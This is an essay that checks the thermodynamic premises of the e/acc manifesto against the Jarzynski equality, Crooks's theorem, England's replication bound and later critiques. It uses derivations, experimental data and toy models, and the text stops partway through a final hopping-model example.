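# The Jarzynski equality, the Crooks theorem and the thermodynamic argument for effective accelerationism

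## What the 2022 post claims, and what the theorems it names say

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022 and advocates faster technological growth, especially in AI. Many of its arguments concern markets and regulation, but one draws on physics. Its proponents hold that thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, makes life, intelligence and growing civilisations more likely because these turn usable energy into waste heat.

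The physical argument appears in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (the Notes), which the pseudonymous Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published on Substack on 10 July 2022. In December 2023, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Mollman (2023) described Verdon as a former Google quantum computing engineer and the founder of Extropic, an AI hardware startup.

The post is a list of bullet points which its authors say they put together quickly, so any orderly version of it is partly a reconstruction. The thermodynamic thread comes down to five premises:

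1. A "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem" yields dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter under an outside drive tends towards arrangements whose formation absorbed and dissipated work from that drive.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy.
3. This bias explains why living things replicate, and makes evolution a special case of the same principle.
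4. Intelligence, firms, states and markets are the same adaptive process running on other scales of time and size.
5. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help the process along.

The Notes also contain arguments against central planning, one of which relies on a theorem about natural selection by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Those arguments could hold even if the thermodynamic one is wrong. Premises 3 to 5 depend much more heavily on premise 2, and premise 2 on premise 1. Jezos and bayeslord specify that they mean "favors" in premise 2 "in terms of probability of existence/occurrence", so one can check the premise against equations.

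### The vocabulary

*Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation* (Crooks, 1999) uses the example of a gas in a cylinder with a movable piston, which illustrates most of the terms. The gas is the system. It exchanges heat through the cylinder walls with the room, which acts as a heat bath because it is so large that it can absorb or release heat without changing temperature. The moving piston is the drive, an outside force that varies in time and does work on the system.

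"One litre of gas at 20 °C" is a macrostate, a description that fits a vast number of exact arrangements of atoms. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about the physics behind e/acc, uses the biological example of a dish that holds 1,000 bacteria. The number of bacteria doesn't specify the position of nearly any atom in the dish. The more arrangements a macrostate allows, the higher its entropy.

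Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work at a given temperature. In *Thanksgiving*, a post on his blog Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll splits the total energy U of a gas into a useful part, the free energy F, and a useless part, the temperature T times the entropy S. So F = U − TS.

Suppose someone pushes the piston in and then waits for the gas to return to room temperature. The push takes work W, and the free energy of the gas changes by ΔF. The excess, W − ΔF, is the dissipated work. Dividing it by T gives the entropy production, the total rise in entropy of the gas and the room together. The second law requires that W be at least ΔF on average. A sudden push dissipates more work than a very slow one, for which W is close to ΔF.

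"On average" hardly matters for a litre of gas, because the work barely differs from one push to the next, but it matters a great deal for a single molecule. Random knocks from the surroundings carry energies of around kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is large for a molecule. Occasionally a push on something that small takes less work than ΔF, and the total entropy falls for that run. The Jarzynski equality and the Crooks theorem are exact statements about how often this happens.

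### The equality and the theorem

Jarzynski (1997), in *A nonequilibrium equality for free energy differences*, replaced the inequality of the second law with an equation:

$$\left\langle e^{-W/kT} \right\rangle = e^{-\Delta F/kT}$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over many repetitions of the same process. An experimenter lets the system settle into equilibrium at temperature T, runs the drive through a set schedule, records W, resets and repeats. W differs from run to run, but the average of exp(−W/kT) does not depend on how fast the drive ran. It gives ΔF, a property of equilibrium states, even if the process drove the system far from equilibrium. This makes the equality useful in practice, and the review *Fluctuations and Irreversibility* (2025) lists molecular simulations and experiments on biomolecules among the equality's uses.

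The exponential gives outsized weight to runs that take little work. A run that takes 3kT less work than ΔF counts about twenty times as much in the average as one that takes exactly ΔF. For the equality to hold, such runs must be rare and most runs must take more work than ΔF. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so the equality implies that the mean of W is at least ΔF, which is the second law.

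Crooks's theorem carries more information. It concerns two processes. In the forward one, the system starts in equilibrium and the drive runs through its schedule. In the reverse one, the system starts in equilibrium at the drive's final setting and the schedule runs backwards: the gas expands at the rate at which it was compressed. Write P_F(W) for the probability that the forward process costs work W, and P_R(−W) for the probability that the reverse process gives the same amount back. Then

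$$\frac{P_F(W)}{P_R(-W)} = e^{(W-\Delta F)/kT}$$

The exponent is the entropy production of the forward run, measured in units of k.

The proof starts with a single path through the system's possible states, along which the system takes in heat Q from the bath. Crooks assumes that the dynamics are microscopically reversible, which means that the probability of this path, given its starting point, divided by the probability of the reversed path under the reversed drive, given its own starting point, is exp(−Q/kT). A path that releases heat into the bath has negative Q, so it is more likely than its reverse. The second factor is the ratio of the probabilities of the two starting points. In equilibrium a state of energy E has probability exp[(F − E)/kT], so the ratio of forward to reverse is exp[(ΔE − ΔF)/kT]. Multiplying the two factors and substituting ΔE = W + Q, from conservation of energy,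 cancels the heat and leaves exp[(W − ΔF)/kT]. This ratio is the same for every path with the same work W, so summing over those paths gives the theorem.

Jarzynski's equality follows in one more line, a route that both Crooks and the review *Fluctuation Theorems* (2007) take. Rearranging the theorem gives

$$P_F(W)\,e^{-W/kT} = P_R(-W)\,e^{-\Delta F/kT}$$

Summing both sides over every possible value of W gives the average of exp(−W/kT) on the left. On the right, the probabilities of the reverse process add up to 1, which leaves exp(−ΔF/kT).

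Both results require the system to start in equilibrium with a heat bath at a definite temperature, and the drive to follow the same schedule in every run. The system need not be in equilibrium when the drive stops. Jarzynski's 1997 proof also assumed that the system interacts only weakly with the bath, and Crooks's proof assumed a finite classical system whose next step depends only on its present state. However, Crooks extended the theorem, in terms of entropy production, to some systems that do not start in equilibrium, such as a fluid under constant shear, provided that their steady state looks the same under time reversal.

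A living cell does not start in equilibrium, and almost nothing about it looks the same in reverse, so neither formula above applies to it as written. This damages premise 1 less than it may seem, because England builds on the path-by-path relation at the root of Crooks's proof, which does not require an equilibrium start.

### A test on single RNA molecules

Collin, Ritort and colleagues (2005), in *Verification of the Crooks fluctuation theorem*, tested the theorem by pulling RNA apart. They attached a small RNA hairpin, a strand folded back on itself, to two DNA handles and held it with optical tweezers, which grip tiny objects with focused light. Moving the trap away unfolded the hairpin, and moving it back at the same speed let it refold. The area under the curve of force against extension gave the work. They did this at three loading rates, in piconewtons per second:

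| Loading rate | Pulls | Mean work to unfold | Mean work returned on refolding | Estimated ΔF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 pN/s | 130 | 110.9 kT | 108.7 kT | 110.0 kT |
| 7.5 pN/s | 380 | 113.8 kT | 106.6 kT | 110.3 kT |
| 20 pN/s | 700 | 115.7 kT | 104.1 kT | 110.2 kT |

As pulling gets faster, the gap between the work put in and the work returned grows from about 2kT to nearly 12kT. But under the theorem, the unfolding and refolding curves must cross where W equals ΔF, because the exponent is zero there, and that point should not depend on speed. They crossed at 110.3 ± 0.5 kT at every speed. After subtracting the energy needed to stretch the handles and the loose strand, the team got 62.8 ± 1.5 kT, or 37.2 kilocalories per mole, for unfolding the hairpin itself. Standard prediction software gave 38 kilocalories per mole.

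A harder case was a three-way RNA junction, where unfolding dissipated tens of kT and the work no longer followed a bell curve. The Crooks theorem predicts that the logarithm of the probability ratio, plotted against work in units of kT, is a straight line with slope 1. For a mutant form of the junction, Collin and colleagues measured a slope of 1.06.

The physics that the Notes invoke is sound, at least at the small scales where anyone can observe it at work. Collin and colleagues thought their method probably stopped working above about 100 kT of dissipation, and Jarzynski had already warned that the need to catch rare low-work runs "pretty much rules out macroscopic systems of interest". A billiard ball that rolls to a stop from one metre per second dissipates about 2 × 10¹⁹ kT. The theorem gives odds of e to that power against a spontaneous rewind. That is true, but at this scale it adds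 nothing of practical use to the second law, and most of what the Notes discuss is larger than a billiard ball.

### The name

No single result matches the phrase "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". Online critics have objected that it combines three separate results, and the standard literature supports them. Crooks (2025), in *On the Fluctuations of Dissipation*, an annotated bibliography of the field, dates the Jarzynski equality to 1997 and the Crooks theorem to 1999, and lists under a separate heading a "generalized fluctuation-dissipation theorem" that Bochkov and Kuzovlev published from 1977 on. Jarzynski (2007), in *Comparison of far-from-equilibrium work relations*, compared his own relation with theirs and found the two similar in structure but not equivalent.

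The ordinary fluctuation-dissipation theorem is older still. Herbert Callen and Theodore Welton proved it in 1951, and Einstein's account of Brownian motion anticipated it. The theorem links how much a system jitters when left alone to how it responds to a gentle push. A pollen grain in water jiggles because molecules strike it, and the same collisions slow it down when it is pulled, so an observer can predict the drag by measuring the jiggling. The theorem applies to systems near equilibrium, whereas the Jarzynski equality and Crooks's theorem matter because they hold far from it.

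Molly White, who writes about the technology industry, made a broader complaint in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*. She thinks the post "name-drops" the theorem to win over technologists who trust anything that sounds scientific. White is not a physicist, and she objects to the rhetoric without identifying a mistake in the physics.

There is a fair amount to say for the phrase all the same. Jarzynski's equality does follow from Crooks's theorem, so joining the two names is natural enough. And both results contain a fluctuation-dissipation relation as a special case. If the work follows a bell curve with variance σ², the average in Jarzynski's equation works out exactly, and

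$$\langle W \rangle - \Delta F = \frac{\sigma^2}{2kT}$$

The left side is the mean dissipated work and the right side measures the fluctuations. Jarzynski called this "a fluctuation-dissipation relation" in 1997. Crooks derived the corresponding formula for entropy production under a time-symmetric drive and called it a version of the standard fluctuation-dissipation relation.

Some of the RNA data fall outside this special case. Collin and colleagues divided the right side of the formula by the left, which should give 1 for a bell curve. For the hairpin, the ratio was between 0.94 and 1.10 at the two faster speeds. The slowest runs were far off, which they attributed to instrument drift. For the ordinary form of the junction, without magnesium, the ratio was 1.75 on unfolding and 0.46 on refolding, although Crooks's theorem held for these molecules too.

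The name is muddled, but there is real physics behind it, and correcting it would not invalidate premise 1. In the post, the phrase links to an encyclopedia article about the Crooks theorem, which is presumably the intended result. The more important question is whether that theorem can support premise 2.

### A process and its own reverse

Crooks illustrated his theorem with a simulated particle that hops around a ring while the energy landscape beneath it shifts one position every eight time steps. The final landscape is equivalent to the initial one, so ΔF = 0. The shifting also looks the same in reverse, so the forward and reverse processes are identical. With both conditions met, the theorem reduces to P(W)/P(−W) = exp(W/kT).

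A stripped-down case shows the numbers. Let the work in each run be either +2kT or −2kT, with nothing in between. The ratio of the two probabilities must be e², about 7.4, so 88% of runs absorb 2kT from the drive and 12% hand 2kT back. The mean work is 2kT × (0.88 − 0.12), or about 1.5kT, and all of it is dissipated. Jarzynski's equality holds as well: 0.88 × e⁻² plus 0.12 × e² comes to 1, which is exp(0). (The bell-curve formula would have given 0.84kT for the dissipation. Shrink the steps to ±0.2kT and it agrees with the true mean, 0.02kT.)

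In the 88-to-12 ratio, the 12% are the 88% played backwards. The exponential factor compares a process with its own reversal, not with a different forward process, so the ratio doesn't show that outcomes that dissipate more are more likely.

Suppose the same kind of drive, again with ΔF = 0, has five possible outcomes. Half of all runs absorb 2kT, and 6.8% return 2kT. One run in a million absorbs 10kT, and one in 22 billion returns 10kT. The remaining 43% involve no work. Both pairs satisfy Crooks's theorem, since 50% divided by 6.8% is about e², and one in a million divided by one in 22 billion is about e¹⁰. Yet runs that absorb 10kT, which dissipate five times as much as those that absorb 2kT, are half a million times rarer. The theorem would also hold if the 10kT runs were common and the 2kT runs rare, provided the ratio within each pair stayed the same. The shape of the energy landscape,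 its barriers and the timing of the drive determine which outcomes are common.

This is the gap between premises 1 and 2. Crooks proved that a strongly dissipative process hardly ever reverses, and "exponentially" is a fair description of that result. Premise 2 uses the word to compare the likelihoods of different possible futures. Ranking two futures with Crooks's relation also requires knowing how likely each is to run in reverse, which cannot be determined from the entropy produced alone. England extended the relation from single paths to macrostates and kept track of those reverse probabilities, beginning with a cell that divides in two.

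## Whether self-replication is favoured because it produces entropy

A bacterium releases heat when it divides, and nobody has ever seen two bacteria turn back into one bacterium and the food that built the other. *Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013) turned this observation into an inequality relating the entropy a replicator produces to how hard its replication is to undo. This inequality is the closest thing in the physics literature to a foundation for premise 3. In that premise, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* explains life's urge to replicate by saying that more entities making entropy faster is "more optimal" thermodynamically.

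That sentence combines a causal claim, that living things replicate because replication produces entropy, with the claim that faster is better. England's inequality is relevant mainly to the causal claim.

### From single arrangements to a dividing cell

England considered a closed flask of nutrient broth that holds one bacterium and sits in a heat bath. Nothing drives the flask from outside, since the fuel is already in the broth. Take two exact arrangements of the atoms in the flask, i and j. Write π(i→j) for the probability that the flask goes from i to j in a set time, and Q for the heat it releases into the bath on the way. (Crooks counted heat in the opposite direction, so the sign differs from the earlier formula.) Microscopic reversibility gives

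$$\frac{\pi(j\to i)}{\pi(i\to j)} = e^{-Q/kT}$$

Biologists observe macrostates, not exact arrangements. Let I be "one bacterium at the start of its division cycle" and II be "two bacteria at the start of theirs". The arrangements within them have probabilities p(i|I) and p(j|II). Averaging the relation above over every path that leads from I to II gives

$$\frac{\pi(II\to I)}{\pi(I\to II)} = \left\langle \frac{p(j|II)}{p(i|I)}\, e^{-Q/kT} \right\rangle$$

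The numerator on the left is the reversal probability. England then used the same property of exponentials that gets the second law out of Jarzynski's equality. Taking logarithms yields

$$\frac{\langle Q\rangle}{kT} + \Delta S_{int} \;\ge\; \ln\frac{\pi(I\to II)}{\pi(II\to I)}$$

where ΔS_int is the change in the flask's own entropy, in units of k. The left side is the total entropy production. If I and II each included every possible arrangement, both probabilities would be 1 and the inequality would reduce to the ordinary second law. For narrower macrostates it is stricter, because a process that is very unlikely to reverse must produce a lot of entropy.

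To apply this to replicators, England supposed that each one makes a copy of itself at a rate g and that a new copy falls apart, back into the exact ingredients that made it, at a rate δ. In a short time dt the two probabilities are g dt and δ dt, so

$$\Delta s_{tot} \ge \ln\frac{g}{\delta}$$

where Δs_tot is the entropy produced per copy.

### A minimum cost

The inequality sets a minimum for the entropy produced per copy. It does not imply that a replicator which produces more entropy will copy itself faster, or that matter will start replicating because doing so produces entropy. Suppose one replicator produces 20 units of entropy per copy and has g/δ = 2, while another produces 10 units and has g/δ = 1,000. Both satisfy the bound, since ln 2 is about 0.7 and ln 1,000 is about 6.9. If δ is the same for both, the second copies itself 500 times as fast while producing half as much entropy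 per copy.

England did write something that sounds like premise 3. Rearranging the bound gives a maximum net growth rate,

$$g_{max} - \delta = \delta\left(e^{\Delta s_{tot}} - 1\right)$$

so of two replicators with the same durability and the same internal entropy change, the one that releases more heat "has the potential to grow accordingly faster". The important word is "potential". A higher ceiling does nothing for a replicator that is nowhere near it, and England thought that *E. coli* might be able to grow dramatically faster than it does on the same heat, if the speed of its ribosomes and other machinery did not hold it back. The formula also offers a route to faster growth that involves no extra heat at all. Because the bound fixes only the ratio of g to δ, a replicator that wears out sooner can copy itself faster at the same cost.

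Nor is there anything special about replication here. The inequality for macrostates covers any process that is hard to reverse, such as a match burning. In the closed flask, moreover, growth is a passing phase. England expected that by the time the contents reached equilibrium, the bacteria would have "starved, perished, and disintegrated". The total entropy is then as high as it can get, and the flask contains no replicators. (The Earth, which sunlight drives continuously, is a different case.)

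A fast replicator comes to dominate a population if it makes copies faster than it loses them, and by a wider margin than its rivals do. This is natural selection. It requires entropy production, but that is not why the replicator spreads.

### RNA, DNA and *E. coli*

England's own examples support this. The simplest is an RNA molecule that chemists evolved in the laboratory to copy itself, with a doubling time of one hour. Each copy requires one new link in the molecule's backbone. Water breaks such a link with a half-life of about four years, and England used this breakage as a stand-in for the reversal of copying. The ratio of the two times is about 35,000 and its natural logarithm is about 10.5, which England converted to a minimum heat release of 7 kilocalories per mole. The reaction releases roughly 10 kilocalories per mole, which is close to that minimum.

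DNA is far more durable, with a corresponding half-life of about 30 million years. The same calculation gives 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction can supply, so a DNA molecule could not copy itself this way at this speed. England suggested that this might be why RNA came before DNA in the origin of life. (Cells do copy DNA at about 1,000 base pairs per second, but they use an enzyme clamped to the strand, which uses extra fuel and should also speed up the reverse reaction.) RNA has the advantage here because its *minimum* dissipation is lower, which would be odd if entropy production as such were favoured.

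For a whole *E. coli* cell, England estimated the chance that two bacteria become one. He put an upper limit on the odds of a cell turning back into sugar, amino acids and oxygen by assuming that this is less likely than water breaking all the cell's peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together, within one division time. The cell has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, each of which lasts around 600 years, and it divides every 20 minutes. The other bacterium must also end up as a single cell. The most likely way is for it to divide and for one daughter to disintegrate too, which doubles the exponent in the estimated probability.

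The result is a minimum of about 42kT of heat for each peptide bond in the new cell, before a correction of at most 10kT for putting its molecules in order. A real *E. coli* in rich broth releases 220kT per bond, or about 1.5 billionths of a joule per division. England concluded that the bacterium produces less than six times the minimum. The figure is sensitive to how one models the disintegration. The preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), gave a minimum of 75kT per bond and put the bacterium at "less than three times" that. In both versions, England found the cell impressive because its heat output was close to the *minimum*.

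### Whether the bound holds

In *Biology and Nonequilibrium*, the mathematical physicist David Ruelle (2015) replaced England's random dynamics with deterministic dynamics and described each macrostate as a collection of long-lived, nearly stable states. If each of these states settles down much faster than the cell divides, this approach yields England's inequality and a close variant that also holds for quantum systems, which is useful because chemistry is quantum mechanical. Ruelle judged that the relations rest on "serious physical ideas" and that the biological discussion deserved "further scrutiny". He also pointed out that the rough estimates would be the same if the bacteria in both macrostates were dead, because the argument doesn't use any subtle difference in entropy between a living and a dead cell.

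Much of the later scrutiny has concerned δ. England defined it as the rate of reversion to the original ingredients, but his estimates use the rate of a different process, breakdown by water. He argued that reversion is rarer than breakdown, so using the larger rate gives a weaker bound that still holds.

Saakian and Qian (2016), in *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III*, argued that death cannot be substituted for reversion, even to get a rough lower bound. The true reverse of a birth, they wrote, is "an infant going back to the mother's womb". They modelled a molecule X that copies itself from food A and decays into waste B through reversible reactions. The free energy released in turning food into waste depends on all four reaction rates. Raising the death rate alone increases that free energy but lowers the logarithm of the ratio of births to deaths. The two quantities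 therefore have no fixed relation, and neither is always larger. A model with only births and deaths can accurately predict the size of a population without giving any information about heat.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, made a stronger objection. England's formula needs growth and reversion both to be first-order, meaning that each replicator has a fixed chance per hour of copying itself and a fixed chance per hour of reverting, however many others there are. Kolchinsky argued that no replicator can have both. The simplest demonstration uses two reactions:

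$$X + A \;\rightleftharpoons\; 2X \qquad\qquad X \;\rightleftharpoons\; A$$

Let n be the concentration of the replicator X and a that of its raw material A. There are four rates:

| Process | Reaction | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | X + A → 2X | κ₁na |
| Uncopying | 2X → X + A | κ₁⁻n² |
| Direct reversion | X → A | κ₂n |
| Spontaneous formation | A → X | κ₂⁻a |

Copying and spontaneous formation both turn one A into one X, so they release the same free energy. The free energy that a reaction releases fixes the ratio of its forward rate to its backward rate. Hence

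$$\frac{\text{copying}}{\text{uncopying}} = \frac{\text{spontaneous formation}}{\text{direct reversion}}$$

X counts as a replicator only if copying is much faster than spontaneous formation. If it is a thousand times faster, uncopying must also be a thousand times faster than direct reversion, so nearly all the molecules that return to A do so by uncopying. But uncopying takes two molecules of X, so its rate grows as n². Doubling the population therefore doubles each molecule's chance of reverting, and there is no constant δ to put into the formula.

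The problem is not confined to this pair of reactions. Kolchinsky extended England's bound to a population of n replicators and obtained

$$\sigma_{rep} \ge \ln\frac{g}{\delta} + \ln n$$

where σ_rep is the entropy produced in building one replicator from its ingredients, leaving out the effect of the population's concentration. With g and δ constant, the right side grows without limit as n does, while σ_rep is finite. The logarithm grows slowly (for a million molecules it is only about 14), so this version mostly shows that the assumptions are inconsistent in principle. The four rates show that the inconsistency is large for any good replicator.

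Real replicators often have constant growth and death rates because they decay into something other than their ingredients. Growth and death are then separate processes with no general thermodynamic link. The assumption that reversion is slower than breakdown can also be wrong. For the RNA molecule, true reversion happens when pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying, attacks the strand, and its speed depends on the pyrophosphate concentration. Kolchinsky cites experiments at raised concentrations in which reversion took as little as a minute per nucleotide, compared with four years for breakdown by water. So England's 7 kilocalories per mole isn't a general minimum.

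The *E. coli* case shows what happens when one uses an observed death rate. The bacteria die at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per generation, and the negative logarithm of that is 7.6. England's figures imply that a division produces about 3.3 × 10¹¹ units of entropy. The bound then reads

$$3.3\times10^{11} \ge 7.6$$

which is true but constrains nothing. A cell would satisfy it with less free energy than it gets from a single molecule of ATP, its main fuel, which supplies about 20kT.

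Kolchinsky's algebra is short enough to check by hand, and it seems decisive against the formula with g and δ. It doesn't affect the inequality between macrostates, which Kolchinsky rederives and relies on. England's figure of 42kT per peptide bond comes from that inequality, so the impossibility result doesn't directly refute the figure. But the figure does require reversion to be less probable than about e^(−6.7 × 10¹⁰), and Kolchinsky doubts that anyone's intuition is reliable for probabilities that small. England does not appear to have published a reply.

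Kolchinsky (2021), in *Thermodynamics of Darwinian evolution in molecular replicators*, derived a bound that may be better than England's. It relates a replicator's fitness and replication rate to the free energy it dissipates per copy, without using a rate of reversion to stand for death. This bound also only limits what a given amount of dissipation permits. Premise 3 requires that dissipation tend to produce replicators, and England's bound does not show this even if every objection to δ fails.

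### Whether faster is better

The claim about speed depends on what "more optimal" means. If it only means "produces more entropy per second", faster entropy production is more optimal by definition, and the phrase cannot explain why anything replicates. The claim is informative if it means that entropy production correlates with something else, such as how well an organism's parts work. Physicists have tested that version in models.

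Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, found three counterexamples. One is kinesin, a protein fuelled by ATP that carries cargo through the cell by walking along protein filaments in 8-nanometre steps. They used a model that other researchers had fitted to experimental data, set the load at about four-fifths of the force that would stall the motor, and varied the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar, which they describe as the typical physiological range. Dissipation rose with ATP concentration throughout this range, but efficiency, the work done on the load divided by the free energy taken from ATP, peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell.

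Baiesi and Maes's second model is a chemical clock, a set of reactions in which the concentrations of chemicals rise and fall in a cycle, as a rough stand-in for the body's 24-hour rhythm. They varied a number ψ that speeds up or slows down two of the reactions by the same factor. Between 0.6 and 1.2, raising ψ lowered the dissipation. The cycles were most regular at an intermediate value, near 0.84. At 0.68 the clock dissipated more and its cycles were less regular. In the remaining model, of a sensor that adjusts to a steady stimulus, the error was also smallest at an intermediate rate of dissipation.

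They traced all this to a general feature of systems far from equilibrium. The rate of any jump between two states is a product of two factors. The first sets how much more likely the jump is than its reverse, and entropy production measures this factor. The second sets how easily the system passes between the two states in either direction, and it cancels out of the ratio of the forward rate to the reverse rate.

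Baiesi and Maes give the example of a particle that hops left and right along a line full of obstacles while a force of strength E pushes it to the right. The obstacles trap the particle more as the force increases. With their choice of trapping, and in suitable units, entropy production is 1 − e^(−E) and the net speed is (1 − e^(−E))/E. Raising E from 2 to 10 increases entropy production by about 16% and cuts the speed by more than three-quarters.

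Dissipation can still be useful. A molecular motor at equilibrium steps backwards as often as forwards, so it must dissipate energy to make net progress. More dissipation sometimes improves performance. Ouldridge, Govern and ten Wolde (2017) studied how cells use one set of molecules to record the state of their receptors, and found that greater accuracy requires more dissipation.

Tabanera-Bravo and Godec (2024), in *Multiple Pareto-optimal solutions of the dissipation-adaptation trade-off*, mapped a similar trade-off for a model of a cell that recovers from a sudden change of temperature by making protective proteins. They varied the strength and speed of this response. Many settings were wasteful because another setting gave a smaller error for the same entropy. Among the best settings, however, a smaller error always meant more entropy. Under some other patterns of disturbance, the set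 of best settings had gaps, so a small change in priorities could switch the cell to a quite different strategy. In this work, a well-adapted cell keeps dissipation as low as it can for the performance it needs, which is nearly the reverse of premise 3.

Molecular machines vary widely in efficiency. Brown and Sivak (2019), in *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines*, report that kinesin dissipates most of the free energy it takes in under physiological conditions. F₁, the part of the enzyme ATP synthase that makes ATP, can come close to 100% efficiency in single-molecule experiments. A defender of the Notes could answer that an efficient F₁ helps the cell divide sooner, producing more cells and so more entropy overall. That may well be right, but in that account the cells multiply because they use their fuel efficiently, and the extra entropy is a result of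 their greater number.

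## Whether driven matter drifts towards states that dissipate more

England's bound on replication concerns a single process, one cell turning into two. Premise 2 compares different futures and holds that those in which matter turns more free energy into entropy are exponentially more likely. To support it, the Notes cite *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014), which derives an equation for the relative odds of two outcomes. The equation has four terms, one of which is the average dissipation. It looks sound, but it yields premise 2 only when the other three terms are the same, or nearly the same, for both futures.

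### Comparing two outcomes

Take a system that starts in macrostate I, with a drive acting on it and a heat bath around it. After a set time it may be in macrostate II or macrostate III. For each outcome, the relation that England used for the dividing cell connects the reversal probability to the entropy produced:

$$\frac{\pi(II\to I)}{\pi(I\to II)} = \left\langle e^{-\Delta s}\right\rangle_{I\to II} \qquad\qquad \frac{\pi(III\to I)}{\pi(I\to III)} = \left\langle e^{-\Delta s}\right\rangle_{I\to III}$$

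Here Δs is the total entropy production of a run, in units of k. Dividing one relation by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi(I\to II)}{\pi(I\to III)} = \ln\frac{\pi(II\to I)}{\pi(III\to I)} - \ln\frac{\left\langle e^{-\Delta s}\right\rangle_{I\to II}}{\left\langle e^{-\Delta s}\right\rangle_{I\to III}}$$

Perunov and colleagues then made two simplifying assumptions. The drive acts for long enough that the system forgets its exact starting arrangement, and all the arrangements within a macrostate are about equally likely. This separates the system's own entropy from the heat it releases:

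$$\ln\frac{\pi(I\to II)}{\pi(I\to III)} = \Delta\ln\Omega + \ln\frac{\pi(II\to I)}{\pi(III\to I)} + \Delta\Psi - \Delta\Phi$$

Each Δ on the right means the value for II minus the value for III.

Ω is the number of arrangements that fit the outcome, so ln Ω is its internal entropy. Other things being equal, an outcome with more arrangements is more likely, as it would be without a drive.

The ratio of reversal probabilities reflects how easily the system moves between the start and each outcome. An outcome is more likely if it is easier to undo. Lowering the barrier between two states speeds up transitions in both directions, so a state that is easy to get back from is usually also easy to reach.

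Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, divided by kT. Without a drive, a system can release heat only by falling to a lower energy, but a driven system can also absorb work and release it to the bath as heat.

Φ corrects for variation around that average. Runs that dissipate little dominate an exponential average, so an outcome whose dissipation varies a lot is less likely than you would expect from its mean dissipation. If the dissipation is spread evenly between 0 and 20 units, Ψ is 10 and Φ is 7, which leaves 3 units to count towards the odds.

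In the journal version of the paper, Perunov, Marsland and England (2016) replaced heat with dissipated work in Ψ and Φ, so those terms already account for the free energy of each outcome, including its internal entropy. They also replaced Δ ln Ω with a term for how far the system is from equilibrium within each macrostate, but kept the reversal probabilities.

The claims also became more modest. The preprint's abstract argued for "a general tendency" towards states formed by reliably absorbing and dissipating work. The journal abstract offers "a simple relationship between outcome-likelihood and dissipative history", and the text calls the idea that driven systems flow towards more dissipation "too simple to be true in general".

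### The condition behind "exponentially favors"

If two outcomes have the same internal entropy, reversal probability and fluctuations, the odds between them are e^ΔΨ, so an outcome that dissipates 5 units more is about 148 times as likely. Premise 2 depends on this exponential preference.

Now suppose that II and III each have probability 0.5, and that reaching II always produces 10 units of entropy while reaching III always produces 20. The reversal probabilities must then be 0.5 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵, for II and 0.5 × e⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁹, for III. With equal internal entropies, the dissipation term favours III by 10 and the reversal term favours II by 10, so they cancel. The extra dissipation makes III much harder to reverse without making it more likely to occur.

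Perunov and colleagues held the other terms fixed because a large collection of particles has so many possible arrangements that even a group with equal internal entropy, all equally accessible from the starting state, should vary widely in how much work their formation absorbs. The likely outcomes within such a group would then look as if they had been selected for reliable dissipation. England (2015), in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, called the existence of such a large and varied group "a speculative hypothesis that must be tested empirically".

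Even if the hypothesis is right, it applies only to comparisons within a group, whereas Premise 2 covers every future, including ones with very different reversal probabilities. Like England's bound, the equation does support the converse, that an outcome which happens nearly every time and hardly ever reverses must have produced a lot of entropy.

### A drive that favours the dissipating route

England's physical intuition is that a drive can push matter over a barrier that random thermal fluctuations would rarely carry it across. If the matter then loses the absorbed energy as heat, it can't use that energy to go back.

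Perunov and colleagues illustrated this with a particle that starts in the middle of three states in a row. All three have energy zero, and a barrier separates the middle state from each neighbour. Let both barriers be 10kT high. Without a drive, the particle is equally likely to hop left or right. The drive raises and lowers the left-hand state's energy and the left-hand barrier's height together by 5kT, and does not affect the right-hand side.

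The hopping rate falls exponentially with the height of the barrier. At the low point of the cycle the left barrier is 5kT high, and the particle hops left at e⁵ (about 148) times the rate at which it hops right. The left-hand state is then at −5kT, so a hop to the left releases 5kT of heat, while a hop to the right releases none. The particle must climb 10kT to return from either side, because the energy of the left-hand state rises and falls with its barrier. The reversal probabilities are therefore equal, and the ratio of the rates is the exponential of the difference in dissipation.

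Averaged over a whole cycle, the ratio is about 27, since some leftward hops happen at less favourable moments. The four-term equation gives the same ratio. Leftward hops release about 4.5kT on average and Φ is about 1.2, so the exponent is about 3.3, and e³·³ is about 27.

The equal climb back is essential, and Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that they contrived it. If the left barrier were 5kT higher throughout the cycle, leftward hops would release as much heat as before but be 148 times rarer. The particle would then go to the right about 85% of the time, even though only the leftward route dissipates any energy.

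The journal version adds a model of two competing replicators, A and B, in which B copies itself faster. Perunov and colleagues compared final populations with roughly equal reversal probabilities, which in this model means roughly equal total numbers. Among these, the populations with the most B were both the likeliest and the ones whose growth had produced the most entropy. (Copying reverses here when two replicators merge into one, which avoids the constant reversion rate that Kolchinsky showed to be impossible.)

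They acknowledged that, even without doing any thermodynamics, anyone would expect the faster replicator to win. They wanted a description that might also work where intuition fails. The difference in dissipation is small. In their plotted example, B grows twice as fast as A, but each copy of A produces on the order of 100 units of entropy and each copy of B produces only about 0.7 more.

### Heat without drift

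Another version of the hopping model shows how a system can dissipate a lot of energy and still end up where it started. It has two states with two separate paths between them. The far state's energy swings between −5kT and +5kT. Path A is easiest to cross when that energy is low, and path B when it is high.

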